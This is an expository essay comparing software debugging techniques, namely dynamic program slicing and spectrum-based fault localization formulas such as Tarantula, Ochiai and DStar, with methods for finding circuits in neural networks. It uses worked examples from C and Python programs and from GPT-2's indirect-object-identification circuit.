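# Fault Localization and Program Slicing as Methods for Finding Circuits in Neural Networks

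## Locating the part responsible: programs and networks

Fault localization is the task of finding which part of a computer program causes a failure. Software engineers have automated much of it. One tool, program slicing, reduces a program to the statements that a chosen value depends on, while others compare successful runs with failed ones. Mechanistic interpretability, a much younger field, studies the internal computations of neural networks, and much of its work is a similar search. A researcher observes a behavior, such as completing a sentence with the right name, and looks for the parts of the network that produce it. The result is a circuit, a subset of the network's parts and connections.

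Interpretability researchers often compare themselves to programmers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) likens their work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Debugging is narrower, because the programmer starts from one behavior and looks only for where it comes from. Searching for a circuit is closer to debugging than to decompiling. Whether debugging methods carry over to networks depends on how much a failing program and a working network have in common.

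### How a program fails

*Causes and Effects in Computer Programs* (Zeller, 2003) describes how a failure develops in steps. A programmer creates a defect, which is a piece of wrong code. Some input then makes the program execute that code, which produces an infection, a wrong value in the program's state (the values its variables hold at that moment). Later statements compute with the wrong value and spread it, and if it reaches the output, somebody sees a failure. The chain can stop at any step, which software testers describe with a model of reaching, infecting and propagating.

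A small C program called `sample`, from Zeller's lecture *How Failures Come to be*, shows the whole chain. It should print its arguments in ascending order. Given 9 8 7, it correctly prints 7 8 9, but given 11 14, it prints 0 11.

The defect is in the call to the sorting routine, `shell_sort`. C gives every program a count, `argc`, of the words on its command line, including the program's own name. `sample` correctly sets aside room for `argc - 1` numbers, but then passes `argc` to `shell_sort` as the number of items to sort, which is one too many. With the input 11 14, the routine sorts 11, 14, and the next value in memory, which happened to be 0. The program then prints the first two sorted values, 0 and 11.

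The run on 9 8 7 executes the same defective code and also sorts one value too many. Zeller's *Isolating Cause-Effect Chains* lists the variables of both runs side by side, and the extra value in the 9 8 7 run is 1961. It sorts to the end, after the three numbers that the program prints, so the output is correct by luck.

A test is an input paired with its correct output. A run passes if it produces that output and fails otherwise. Here the same faulty code produces one passing run and one failing run, and a programmer who had tried only 9 8 7 would have had no reason to look for a bug.

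### A network as a graph

Most circuit research concerns transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer processes a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector for each position. Elhage and colleagues call the running value of these vectors the residual stream. Two kinds of component read from the stream and add their results back into it. An attention head moves information between positions. It assigns a weight to each earlier position and copies some of the information there in proportion to the weight. An MLP layer transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

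GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads and one MLP layer in each. Since components only ever add to the stream, its final vector is a plain sum (leaving aside some rescaling along the way):

final vector = input embedding + outputs of 144 heads + outputs of 12 MLP layers

A component can therefore read the output of any component in any earlier layer. The computational graph represents these connections, with a node for each component and an edge wherever one component's output can enter another's input. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) searched a graph of GPT-2 small with about 32,000 edges. That count treats the three inputs of each attention head separately: the query and key, which determine where the head attends, and the value, which determines what it copies.

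A researcher looking for a circuit chooses how finely to divide the network. Conmy and colleagues note that the nodes can be whole attention heads and MLP layers or single neurons, with or without a separate node for each token position. A programmer can likewise look for the faulty file, function or statement, but whoever wrote the program has already divided it into these units.

A circuit is a subgraph of the network's computational graph. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) distinguishes circuits that account for a capability across a dataset of prompts from circuits that trace how the network handles one prompt. Debugging methods divide in the same way, into those that need many runs of a program and those that analyze a single run.

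The common test bed has been *indirect object identification*, in which the model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The correct answer is simply the name that appears only once. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the task for GPT-2 small, and *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) still treats it as the canonical one.

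The usual measure of success is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues found a mean of 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on the same task, presumably because it counts an answer as right only if no other word scores higher.

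Finding out what the network does with the repeated name also requires a prompt without a repeated name. Wang and colleagues kept the sentence but used three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". The grammar stays the same, but there is no longer a single right answer. The original sentence is the behavior prompt, and the altered one is the contrast prompt.

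Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred before. The S-Inhibition Heads carry that signal to the end of the sentence, where it makes the Name Mover Heads attend less to "John". The Name Mover Heads attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output. When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average on contrast prompts, leaving the MLP layers unchanged, 87% of the logit difference remained.

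### Three meanings of "responsible"

A part of a system can be responsible for an output in more than one sense, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another. In *Fixing the Defect*, Zeller lists five kinds of clue for debugging, three of which match the senses that matter here: dependences, anomalies and causes.

An output depends on a part if it was computed, directly or through other values, from what the part produced. The 0 that `sample` printed came from `a[0]`, the first entry of its array. The sort had moved it there from `a[2]` after comparing it with 11 and 14, and had reached `a[2]` only because of the size it received. Dynamic slicing collects dependences like these by working backward from an output through a single run. It is mainly useful for ruling out parts as the cause of a failure. In a program as small and interconnected as `sample`, it rules out very little, since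 most of the statements contributed to the 0.

An anomaly is an association between a part and a behavior, where the part is active when the behavior occurs and inactive when it does not. For example, a function that runs only in failing runs is worth inspecting. Spectrum-based fault localization looks for these associations systematically by recording which parts are active in each of many runs and ranking them by how closely their activity correlates with failure. Probing is a related method in interpretability, in which a researcher trains a small classifier to predict a property of the input or output from a layer's activations.

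Küçük, Henderson and Podgurski (2021) point out that most statistical fault localization measures correlation and is open to confounding. The thesis *Statistical causal analysis for fault localization* reaches the same conclusion through a causal analysis of the standard formulas. In `sample`, failure doesn't even correlate with which lines are executed. The runs on 11 14 and 9 8 7 both execute the defective call and every line of the sorting routine, so their records of executed lines are the same.

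In the third, causal sense, a part is responsible if changing it changes the behavior. Zeller halted the passing run at the start of `shell_sort` and set one array entry to the value it had in the failing run, 0 instead of 7. The program then printed 0 8 9. So the 0 in that entry causes the failure, and it took an experiment to establish this. Delta debugging automates the search for differences between runs that cause a failure. Activation patching, which replaces a component's value in one run with its value from another, is the same kind of experiment on a network, and attribution scores estimate the result of patching from gradients.

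All three senses apply to the name task. The logits depend on every one of the 144 heads, because every head adds to the stream. Wang and colleagues also found an association: the more weight a Name Mover Head places on a name, the more strongly it writes in that name's favor, with a correlation above 0.81. For causal evidence, they substituted values from contrast prompts on the direct path from heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 to the output (the first number is the layer, the second the head), and the logit difference fell sharply. The dependence does not distinguish any head from the others, and the correlation would hold even if some other head cancelled what the Name Movers wrote.

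Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that interpretability papers often describe evidence of association in causal language. For example, if a layer's activations predict whether a model will refuse a request, then refusal can be decoded from that layer. But the layer doesn't necessarily compute refusal, because something earlier in the network could be driving both the activations and the refusal. Intervening removes this doubt, but if ablating a circuit (overwriting its values with uninformative ones) changes the behavior, the effect has been shown only for that ablation on those prompts, and ablating a different circuit might have had the same effect.

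### Where the match holds and where it breaks

Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, sets a network's parameters beside a compiled program, its activations beside the program's state, and a neuron or a direction in activation space beside a variable. To locate the source of one behavior, the pairs that matter are these:

| Program | In `sample` | Network | In the name task |
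|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | `shell_sort(a, argc)` | Component | Head 9.9 |
| Value of a variable | `a[2]` = 0 | Activation | Output vector of head 9.9 |
| Failing run | 11 14 | Run on the behavior prompt | "… John gave a drink to" |
| Passing run | 9 8 7 | Run on the contrast prompt | "… Carol gave a drink to" |
| Test | Are the numbers in order? | Metric | Logit difference |

The table has no row for the defect, and I think it cannot have one.

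The table has no row for the defect, because a network has no intended code for its actual code to deviate from. Olah says in a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, that training turns an objective directly into parameters, with nothing like source code in between. This matters because Zeller requires every link in an infection chain to pass two checks. It must be a cause, so that changing it makes the failure go away, and it must also be wrong. `sample` shows why the first check is not enough. If the loop in `shell_sort` stops one step earlier, 11 14 comes out in order, because the routine no longer touches the stray value. The loop is therefore a cause, but it isn't wrong, and the change would leave the last item unsorted for any caller that passed the correct size. Zeller says that to call something an error, one must have a correction in mind. Nobody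 has one for head 9.9, and if two different sets of components both pass the causal check, there is no specification to decide between them.

Another difference is that nearly every component of a network runs on every input. Programs branch, and someone debugging one learns much from seeing which branches a run took. The heads of a transformer layer all run in parallel on every token, so a list of the components that ran would be the same for the behavior prompt and the contrast prompt. The two identical records of executed lines that made `sample` an unusual program would be ordinary for a network. Exceptions include neurons whose activation functions output exactly zero on many inputs, and mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3 (an example from Barez and colleagues), in which each token passes through only a few of the available MLP blocks. To call a head in GPT-2 small "active",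 one must first decide how much activity counts.

A program test either passes or fails, but a network's logit difference can fall from 3.56 to 3.4, and researchers have to decide whether that counts as a change in behavior. Some heads in the circuit of Wang and colleagues account for as little as 1% of the logit difference. Others reduce it, and substituting contrast values for heads 10.7 and 11.10 made the model favor the right name more. The search used by Conmy and colleagues discards edges that fall below a chosen threshold, so the size of the resulting circuit depends on that choice.

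Finally, the behavior under study may be correct, as it is here. "Failing run" in the table then just means a run that shows the behavior. The list of responsible parts is also likely to be longer, because a correct answer usually needs many parts to work together, whereas a failure can come from a single wrong argument in a single call.

Networks also fail, and the debugging setup seems to fit those cases more closely. Wang and colleagues caused failures on purpose by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, so that both names occurred twice. The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. They designed these prompts to exploit the circuit's reliance on repetition to rule out a name, though they did not work out everything that happens inside the model when it processes them. If their account is right, largely the same parts produce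 both the right and wrong answers, so a search for the components responsible for a failure would lead to heads that are behaving as usual.

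## Dynamic slicing: following dependences back from an output

A programmer who sees a wrong number usually works backward from the line that printed it to the lines that computed it. *Program Slicing* (Weiser, 1984) turned this habit into an algorithm, after an earlier study found that experienced programmers do it mentally. The programmer chooses a slicing criterion, which is a statement and some variables of interest at that statement. A slice is a runnable program made by deleting statements from the original. On every input for which the original halts, the slice gives those variables the same values at that statement.

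By this definition every program is a slice of itself, so the difficulty is finding a small one. Weiser showed that no algorithm can always find the smallest. Suppose a program performs some arbitrary calculation and then sets x to 1. The line that sets x belongs in the smallest slice for x only if the calculation finishes, and no algorithm can determine that for every program. Slicing tools therefore compute slices that may be larger than necessary, by following two kinds of dependence. A statement has a data dependence on any statement that wrote a value it uses. It has a control dependence on a test, such as an `if` or `while` condition, that determines whether it runs.

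Weiser's static slices follow every dependence that could arise on some input. Korel and Laski's *Dynamic Program Slicing* (1988) added a specific input and moment in the run to the criterion, giving a dynamic slice that keeps only what mattered in that run. Agrawal and Horgan's 1990 paper, also titled *Dynamic Program Slicing*, gives an example program that sets Y in one of three ways, depending on whether X is negative, zero or positive. The static slice for Y has six statements, including all three assignments. When X is −1, the dynamic slice has three: the one that reads X, the one that tests its sign, and the assignment that ran.

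### Slicing nine lines by hand

The following program, adapted from another of Agrawal and Horgan's examples, should add up the whole numbers from 1 to n. The defect is in line 3, where y should start at 1.

```
1  n = int(input())
2  z = 0
3  y = 0
4  i = 1
5  while i <= n:
6      z = z + y
7      y = y + 1
8      i = i + 1
9  print(z)
```

Given the input 1, it prints 0 instead of 1. The run has ten steps, because line 5 executes twice:

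| Step | Line | Effect | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | n = 1 | |
| 2 | 2 | z = 0 | |
| 3 | 3 | y = 0 | |
| 4 | 4 | i = 1 | |
| 5 | 5 | 1 ≤ 1 is true | steps 1 and 4 |
| 6 | 6 | z = 0 | steps 2 and 3; test in step 5 |
| 7 | 7 | y = 1 | step 3; test in step 5 |
| 8 | 8 | i = 2 | step 4; test in step 5 |
| 9 | 5 | 2 ≤ 1 is false | steps 1 and 8; test in step 5 |
| 10 | 9 | prints 0 | step 6 |

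The slice from the printed value starts at step 10, which uses the z written by step 6. Step 6 used the z from step 2 and the y from step 3, and it ran because the test in step 5 was true. That test used n from step 1 and i from step 4, and there are no further dependences to follow. The slice contains lines 1 to 6 and line 9. It includes the defect and excludes lines 7 and 8, which ran too late to affect the printed value.

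A slice is more precise when the slicer records more of the run. Agrawal and Horgan's simplest method marks only which lines ran. It would keep lines 7 and 8, since line 6 can use the value of y set on line 7 and the loop test can use the value of i set on line 8. Marking only the dependences that arose during the run removes line 7 but keeps line 8, because the second loop test did use the new value of i. To remove line 8 too, the slicer has to treat the two executions of line 5 as separate nodes in a graph. This graph grows with the length of the run, so Agrawal and Horgan also describe a smaller version that merges nodes with the same history.

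### Too many statements, and some missing

Ruling out two of nine lines isn't much help. When the same program is given the input 2, the slice includes all nine lines, because the second pass through the loop uses the y from line 7 and the i from line 8.

In *Locating Causes of Program Failures*, Cleve and Zeller (2005) compared ways to find defects in C programs of 170 to 560 lines. They assumed that a dynamic slice from the program's output would equal the set of executed statements, reasoning that a statement that ran without influencing the output would be an anomaly. They did not measure whether this was true, and the assumption suits small programs with one purpose better than large ones with many separate jobs.

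A narrower criterion can produce a much smaller slice. Korel and Laski traced a sorting program on the list 2, 4, which is already in order, and treated each array entry as a separate variable. The slice for the second entry had just two statements, the one that read the list and the one that printed it. A static slicer that treated the array as one variable would have included the sorting code too.

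Slices can also leave out the defect. Suppose someone corrects line 3 of the summing program but mistypes line 8 as `i = i + 2`. Given the input 2, the loop stops after one pass and the program prints 1 instead of 3. The backward trace from the output leads to line 6, the starting values and the first loop test. It never reaches line 8, because that line affected the output only by preventing a second pass, and statements that don't run leave no dependences to follow.

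*Towards Locating Execution Omission Errors* (Zhang, Tallam and colleagues) gives a real case from the compression program gzip. A wrong assignment leaves a variable false, so the program skips a branch that should have set a flag, and a wrong 0 reaches the output. The dynamic slice of that 0 has four statements, and the wrong assignment is not among them.

Relevant slicing is meant to fix this. *An Efficient Relevant Slicing Method for Debugging*, by Gyimóthy, Beszédes and Forgács, defines a relevant slice as also including statements that did not affect the value but could have if they had evaluated differently. In the summing program, the second loop test is one of these statements, because line 6 would have changed z again if the test had been true. Following the test's dependences leads to line 8 and the typing error.

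The cost is that "could have" comes from reading the code, which has to allow for things that can never happen. In gzip, the relevant slice reaches the wrong assignment, but it also takes in a later test that had no way of changing the wrong byte. Each false dependence leads to others. Zhang and colleagues point out that the number of distinct lines may hardly grow while the number of executed steps to inspect grows by orders of magnitude. Their alternative is to run the program again and force the test to go the other way. If the suspect value changes, they add a dependence. Switching the skipped branch in gzip changed the flag, while switching the later test left the wrong byte alone. This is no longer pure tracing, since every added dependence now rests on an experiment and costs another run. (Dual slicing, the subject of Weeratunge, Zhang and colleagues, in *Analyzing Concurrency Bugs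 using Dual Slicing*, uses a second run for comparison instead.)

It's hard to say how often omission errors matter in practice. *A Study of Effectiveness of Dynamic Slicing in Locating Real Faults* (Zhang, Gupta and Gupta) examined 19 bugs from widely used software. Slices that followed only data dependences captured 12 of them. The other 7 needed full slices, which also follow control dependences. Ordinary slicing therefore caught all 19, which suggests that omission errors are not typical, though 19 bugs is a small sample.

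### Deleting code instead of tracing it

*ORBS*, by Binkley, Gold and colleagues, avoids reasoning about dependences by taking Weiser's definition literally. It deletes lines, rebuilds the program, runs it on chosen inputs, and keeps the deletion if the variable in the criterion takes the same values as in the original. It works from the last line to the first and repeats until it can delete nothing more. Some lines, such as the opening and closing lines of an `if` block, can only be deleted together, so when a deletion stops the program from compiling, the tool tries deleting two adjacent lines and then three.

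Observation-based slicing can be used without analyzing the programming language. In one example, a Python script connects a Java program that counts characters with a C program that looks up currency and decimal symbols. Slicing on the number of dots removed the digit counter from the Java code, the currency lookup from the C code, and one of the script's two calls to the C program. A conventional slicer would have needed a shared model of all three languages.

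On the summing program, though, ORBS can delete the defect that a programmer is looking for. With the input 1, z is 0 before and after the loop, because the defect in line 3 causes the loop to add a wrong 0. ORBS can therefore delete the body of the loop, then the loop, and finally everything except `z = 0`. The result is a correct slice because it reproduces the observed value, but that value is the failure, and the slice no longer contains its cause. Dynamic slicing kept line 3 because line 6 used its value, whether or not that value affected the result.

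The same choice between tracing and deletion arises in neural networks. Tracing shows what contributed to an output, and deletion shows what can be removed without changing it. Conmy and colleagues search for circuits by deletion, removing edges and checking the output each time. Most of the methods described below use tracing.

### Why a network slice needs a threshold

A neuron in a fully connected layer computes a weighted sum of all the neurons in the layer before it:

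y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

Every term with a nonzero weight and a nonzero input is a data dependence, so following dependences back from an output reaches nearly all of each preceding layer. Since nearly every component runs on every input, the dynamic slice is almost as large as the static one, and both include almost the whole network.

A few dependences can be excluded exactly. A rectifier (ReLU) outputs zero whenever its input is negative, and a max-pooling unit passes on only the largest of its inputs. These are the closest a simple network comes to a branch not taken in a program, but they don't remove enough of the graph to make it readable.

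A program statement either contributed to a value or did not, but *Dynamic Slicing for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Li et al., 2020) notes that almost all neurons in a network contribute "more or less". A slicer for networks therefore needs a measure of how much each neuron contributed and a rule for which contributions are too small to include. The definition of a slice specifies neither, and different choices give different slices of the same run.

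### NNSlicer step by step

Zhang and colleagues built NNSlicer, a tool for convolutional networks that classify images. Its slicing criterion is a set of input images and a set of output neurons, such as the neuron for "cat".

The tool first runs the whole training set through the network and records each neuron's average activation. This gives a neutral value to compare with, because a neuron that outputs 5 on every image has not reacted to any of them. It then runs the image of interest and computes each neuron's deviation:

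Δy = activation on this image − average activation

A large deviation shows that the neuron reacted to the image, but perhaps not that it affected the chosen output. Later layers may ignore it. So NNSlicer next works backward from the output. Each neuron has a running contribution C, which starts at zero for everything behind the output. When the trace reaches a neuron n with contribution Cₙ, every neuron i that feeds it receives a local score:

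local scoreᵢ = Cₙ × Δyₙ × wᵢΔxᵢ

Here wᵢΔxᵢ is the part of the weighted sum that comes from neuron i's own deviation. The tool adds only the sign of the score, +1 or −1, to neuron i's contribution, because scores from different kinds of operation have different scales. It then repeats the process from every neuron with a nonzero contribution.

Suppose an output neuron has C = 1 and three neurons feed it. To keep the arithmetic simple, let all the averages be zero.

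| Neuron | Weight | Deviation | Product | Added to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 9 | 18 | +1 |
| Q | 1 | −3 | −3 | −1 |
| R | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | nothing |

The output's deviation is the sum of the products, 15.2. P and R raised the output, and Q lowered it. The tool discards as many of the weakest inputs as it can while keeping their combined effect, as a fraction of the neuron's activation, below a threshold θ. Dropping R changes the output by 0.2/15.2, or about 1%. Dropping Q as well would change it by 2.8/15.2, or 18%. With θ at 5%, the tool therefore discards only R.

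The signs carry over to the next layer back. If a neuron S helped push Q below its average, its score is (−1) × (−3) × (a negative number), which is negative. S counts against the output because it strengthened Q's negative effect on it. Given several images, the tool adds up each neuron's and connection's contributions across them, and the slice consists of those whose total is not zero.

These rules can miss important neurons in two ways. First, a neuron that strongly supports the output through one connection and weakly opposes it through another gets +1 and −1. These sum to zero, so the neuron is left out of the slice and the trace stops there. Second, the rule for rectifiers passes nothing back when the rectifier's input is negative. If a neuron is usually active but inactive on this image, its inactivity can count toward the output because it deviates from the average, but the tool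 will not trace what made the neuron inactive. Omission errors cause much the same problem in programs.

Zhang and colleagues tested the slices in three applications, including detecting adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to make the network misclassify them. They used ResNet10, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. They trained a decision tree to predict the class from the slices of 10,000 normal images, and treated an image as adversarial if the tree and the network disagreed. Over 17 kinds of attack, this method caught every adversarial image, with an average precision of 83%. An earlier method that traces paths through the network also caught them all, with a precision of 67%. A decision tree trained on raw activations instead of slices caught 63%.

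The test set contained equal numbers of adversarial images and their normal originals. Since the detector caught every adversarial image, a precision of 83% means that it also flagged about one normal image in five, which is a lot of false alarms for a system in use. Still, the slices evidently carry information about how the network reached its answer that is harder to get from the activations alone.

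In the pruning test, Zhang and colleagues sliced for a chosen subset of the ten classes and deleted the connections that contributed least. With 55% of its weights removed and no retraining, the network still classified the chosen classes with about 80% accuracy. Accuracy on the other classes fell much further, so the slices were specific to their outputs, but they were still large, containing nearly half of the network. Slicing for all ten classes at once, or deleting the smallest weights, worked well only until about 45% of the weights had been removed.

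The last test hid the half of the parameters that mattered most to the target classes, and an attacker tried to recover them by retraining. Even with 50,000 images, accuracy on those classes stayed below 10%, which is no better than guessing. When the hidden parameters were chosen in other ways, accuracy exceeded 30%. None of the three tests used a slice to explain why a network made a particular mistake, and Zhang and colleagues leave debugging to future work. Slicing was also slow, taking about 40 seconds per image on ResNet10 and about nine minutes on ResNet18, which has 11 million parameters.

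### Proofs and rankings

Weiser's definition guaranteed that a slice behaves like the original, but NNSlicer does not. Lahav and Katz (2021), in *Pruning and Slicing Neural Networks using Formal Verification*, restore this guarantee with a verifier, a program that proves statements about a network's behavior. They remove a neuron only if the verifier proves that the smaller network is equivalent to the original, either exactly or within a set tolerance. Combined with slicing, this method produces a family of very small networks that are together equivalent to the large one. The tolerance is still a threshold, but it limits the error in the output, which is what users care about, rather than an internal score.

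*NeuSemSlice* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) drops the requirement to trace dependences. It uses "slicing" to mean giving every neuron a contribution score and keeping the neurons that score highest. Some of the scores it tries come from a backward pass, but others are just the average or variance of a neuron's activation, calculated without considering what the neuron feeds into.

NeuSemSlice tested such scores by setting groups of neurons to zero in the image classifier VGG-16 and measuring the loss of accuracy. If the scores were good, removing a higher-ranked group would always reduce accuracy more. Scores computed over the whole dataset failed this test. For instance, when neurons were ranked by average activation, removing those between the top 20% and 30% reduced accuracy more than removing those between the top 10% and 20%. Scoring separately for each class worked better, which is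 a reason to keep the criterion specific. The method therefore picks critical neurons class by class, checks that those it picks in each layer represent what the whole layer encodes, and merges the sets. When the model made errors on new data, retraining only the critical neurons meant adjusting about 61% of the parameters on average. This may be useful for maintaining a model, but 61% is too many for finding the source of one behavior.

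### Tracing through transformers

NNSlicer has no rule for attention, which sums vectors using weights that the network computes anew for each input. *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) handles attention by treating the weights from the run as fixed. Each head then adds a plain sum of vectors to the residual stream, one from each earlier position. Each point in the stream is also a sum of the stream's previous value and the output that a head or MLP layer has just added.

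For each sum, they ask how close each term comes to the total. Write |v| for the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. The score of a term z in a total y is

max(0, |y| − |y − z|)

and dividing by the scores of all the terms gives z's share. If y = (4, 2) is the sum of (4, 1), (1, 1) and (−1, 0), the scores are 5, 2 and 0, and the shares are 71%, 29% and 0%. The trace starts from the final vector at the last position, follows every edge whose share exceeds a threshold, and continues from wherever those edges lead. This is a backward dynamic slice with weights, and it needs only one run of the network.

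An edge weight here measures how much of a vector came from a given source. The term (−1, 0) changed the total but gets no weight because it points away from the result. NNSlicer would have kept it with a minus sign. The slicing criterion is the whole final vector rather than the logit difference between two names, so a route for the name task includes heads that would help build the final vector for almost any sentence.

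Attribution graphs use smaller units and a more specific criterion. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced them in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They first train a cross-layer transcoder as a substitute for the MLP layers. It consists of many features that are usually easier to interpret than neurons, and only a few are active at any position. For one prompt, they hold the attention weights and rescaling factors at their values from the original run. They also add an error term at every layer and position for whatever the features fail to reproduce, so that the substitute gives exactly the original output.

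With all of that fixed, the input to each feature is a linear function of the active features before it. The weight of an edge is the source feature's activation multiplied by the total strength of its direct connections to the target. The weights entering a feature add up to its input, apart from a constant. If a feature's input is 10 and an edge into it has weight 3, the source supplied 3 of the 10. Unlike the shares in an information flow route, these weights can be negative.

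The full graph is too large to read, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. They take the absolute values of the weights and rescale them so that the edges into each node add up to 1. They then multiply the weights along each path from a node to the output and add up the results to get the node's total influence. They keep the most influential nodes until these account for 80% of the influence, then prune the edges in the same way with a threshold of 98%. The user chooses both thresholds, as with θ in NNSlicer.

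Error nodes in the graph represent what the features miss. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a backward trace stops there, as it would at a call to a library whose source code is missing. Ameisen and colleagues score a graph by how much of the weight entering its nodes comes from features and input tokens rather than errors, counting influential nodes more heavily. Without the error terms, their largest substitute for an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on only about half of the test prompts. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a complete graph is exact only for the substitute, which may reach the same output as the original network by different steps.

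Holding attention fixed leaves another serious gap, as the name task shows. The S-Inhibition Heads matter because they change where the Name Mover Heads attend. A trace with fixed attention weights can run from the logit for "Mary" through a Name Mover Head to the word "Mary" in the prompt, and it can count whatever the S-Inhibition Heads add directly to the final vector. But it misses their effect on where the Name Movers attend, because it treats that attention as a constant. This is like following a program's data dependences and ignoring its control dependences, which would have missed 7 of the 19 real bugs.

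Later methods trace the attention weights as well. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) splits each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the attending position and one at the position it attends to. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes ACC++, a 2026 method that works from the query and key matrices that set the attention weights and again needs only one forward pass. Franco and colleagues, who developed ACC++, used it to trace the name task prompt by prompt and found that the circuits fall into families, which appear to follow the sentence template. Dynamic slices of a program also vary with the input, as Agrawal and Horgan's did with the sign of X. A single circuit for the whole task would hide this variation.

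## Spectrum-based fault localization: comparing activity across many runs

A dynamic slice covers a single run, but most programs come with a suite of tests. Spectrum-based fault localization uses the whole suite to rank the program's lines. Its only input is a spectrum, which records the lines each test executed and whether the test passed.

### Four counts and three formulas

For each line, the tool counts four kinds of run:

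- ef: failing runs that executed the line
- nf: failing runs that did not
- ep: passing runs that executed the line
- np: passing runs that did not

Let F be the number of failing runs (ef + nf) and P the number of passing runs (ep + np). A formula combines the counts into a suspiciousness score. Three of the best known are:

Tarantula = (ef/F) / (ef/F + ep/P)

Ochiai = ef / √(F × (ef + ep))

DStar = ef³ / (ep + nf)

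Tarantula compares the share of failing runs that executed a line with the share of passing runs that did. The line scores 0.5 if the two shares are equal and 1 if only failing runs executed it. Ochiai is the geometric mean of the share of failing runs that executed the line (ef/F) and the share of the line's runs that failed (ef/(ef + ep)). The formula comes from Akira Ochiai's 1957 study of the distribution of soles, a type of flatfish, around Japan. DStar scores have no upper limit. DStar's exponent is adjustable and commonly set to 3, and a higher exponent favors lines that many failing runs executed.

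Abou Assi, Trad and colleagues (2018), in *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark*, use a standard teaching example, a function that should return the median of three numbers. Here it is in Python, with the defect in line 6:

```
1   m = z
2   if y < z:
3       if x < y:
4           m = y
5       elif x < z:
6           m = y        # should be m = x
7   else:
8       if x > y:
9           m = y
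10      elif x > z:
11          m = x
12  return m
```

Six tests produce this spectrum:

| Test | x, y, z | Lines executed | Returns | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | 3, 3, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 12 | 3 | pass |
| t2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 12 | 2 | pass |
| t3 | 3, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 7, 8, 9, 12 | 2 | pass |
| t4 | 5, 5, 5 | 1, 2, 7, 8, 10, 12 | 5 | pass |
| t5 | 5, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 12 | 4 | pass |
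| t6 | 2, 1, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 12 | 1 | fail |

For line 6, ef is 1 and ep is 1, so Tarantula gives 1/(1 + 1/5), or 0.833, and Ochiai gives 1/√2, or about 0.71. The full ranking is:

| Lines | ef | ep | Tarantula | Ochiai | DStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.833 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.714 | 0.58 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.625 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 1, 2, 12 | 1 | 5 | 0.500 | 0.41 | 0.2 |
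| 4, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 0 | 1 or 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Line 11 never runs, so it has no score. All three formulas rank the defect first, even though t1 executes the same lines as the failing test and passes. Without t1, line 6 would score 1.0 on Tarantula. The other four passing tests separate line 6 from the rest. A dynamic slice of t6 would contain lines 2, 3, 5, 6 and 12 but would not rank them.

### No formula is best for everything

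With only one failing test, the three formulas had to rank the lines in the same order. Their rankings can differ in a program with 4 failing tests and 100 passing ones. Say line A runs in one failing test and no passing tests, while line B runs in all four failing tests and four passing ones. Tarantula ranks A higher, giving it 1 and B 0.96. Ochiai and DStar both rank B higher. Ochiai gives B 0.71 and A 0.5, and DStar gives B 16 and A 0.33.

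If the program has a single defect, B is the better guess, because A could not have caused the other three failures. This reasoning assumes that every failing test executes a defect that causes it to fail, as Steimann, Frenkel and Abreu state in *Threats to the Validity and Value of Empirical Assessments* (2013). If there is only one defect, every failing test must execute it. Ochiai favors lines that every failing test executes, while Tarantula can give a top score to a line that only one failing test executes.

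In fact, given a single defect, Ochiai never ranks it lower than Tarantula does. Tarantula's order depends only on the ratio ep/ef, with lower ratios more suspicious. Squaring Ochiai and dropping the constant F leaves

ef / (1 + ep/ef)

The defective line has the highest possible ef, so another line can score higher on Ochiai only if its ep/ef is lower. That line would then score higher on Tarantula too.

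In 2013, Xie and colleagues used proofs to compare formulas, again for programs with one defect. They found that a few are maximal, meaning that no other formula does at least as well on every program and better on some. *Human Competitiveness of Genetic Programming in Spectrum-Based Fault Localisation* (2017) studied formulas that a computer evolved by repeatedly combining and altering earlier ones. Yoo, Xie and colleagues proved that some of these are also maximal, so no human-designed formula can outperform them in this sense.

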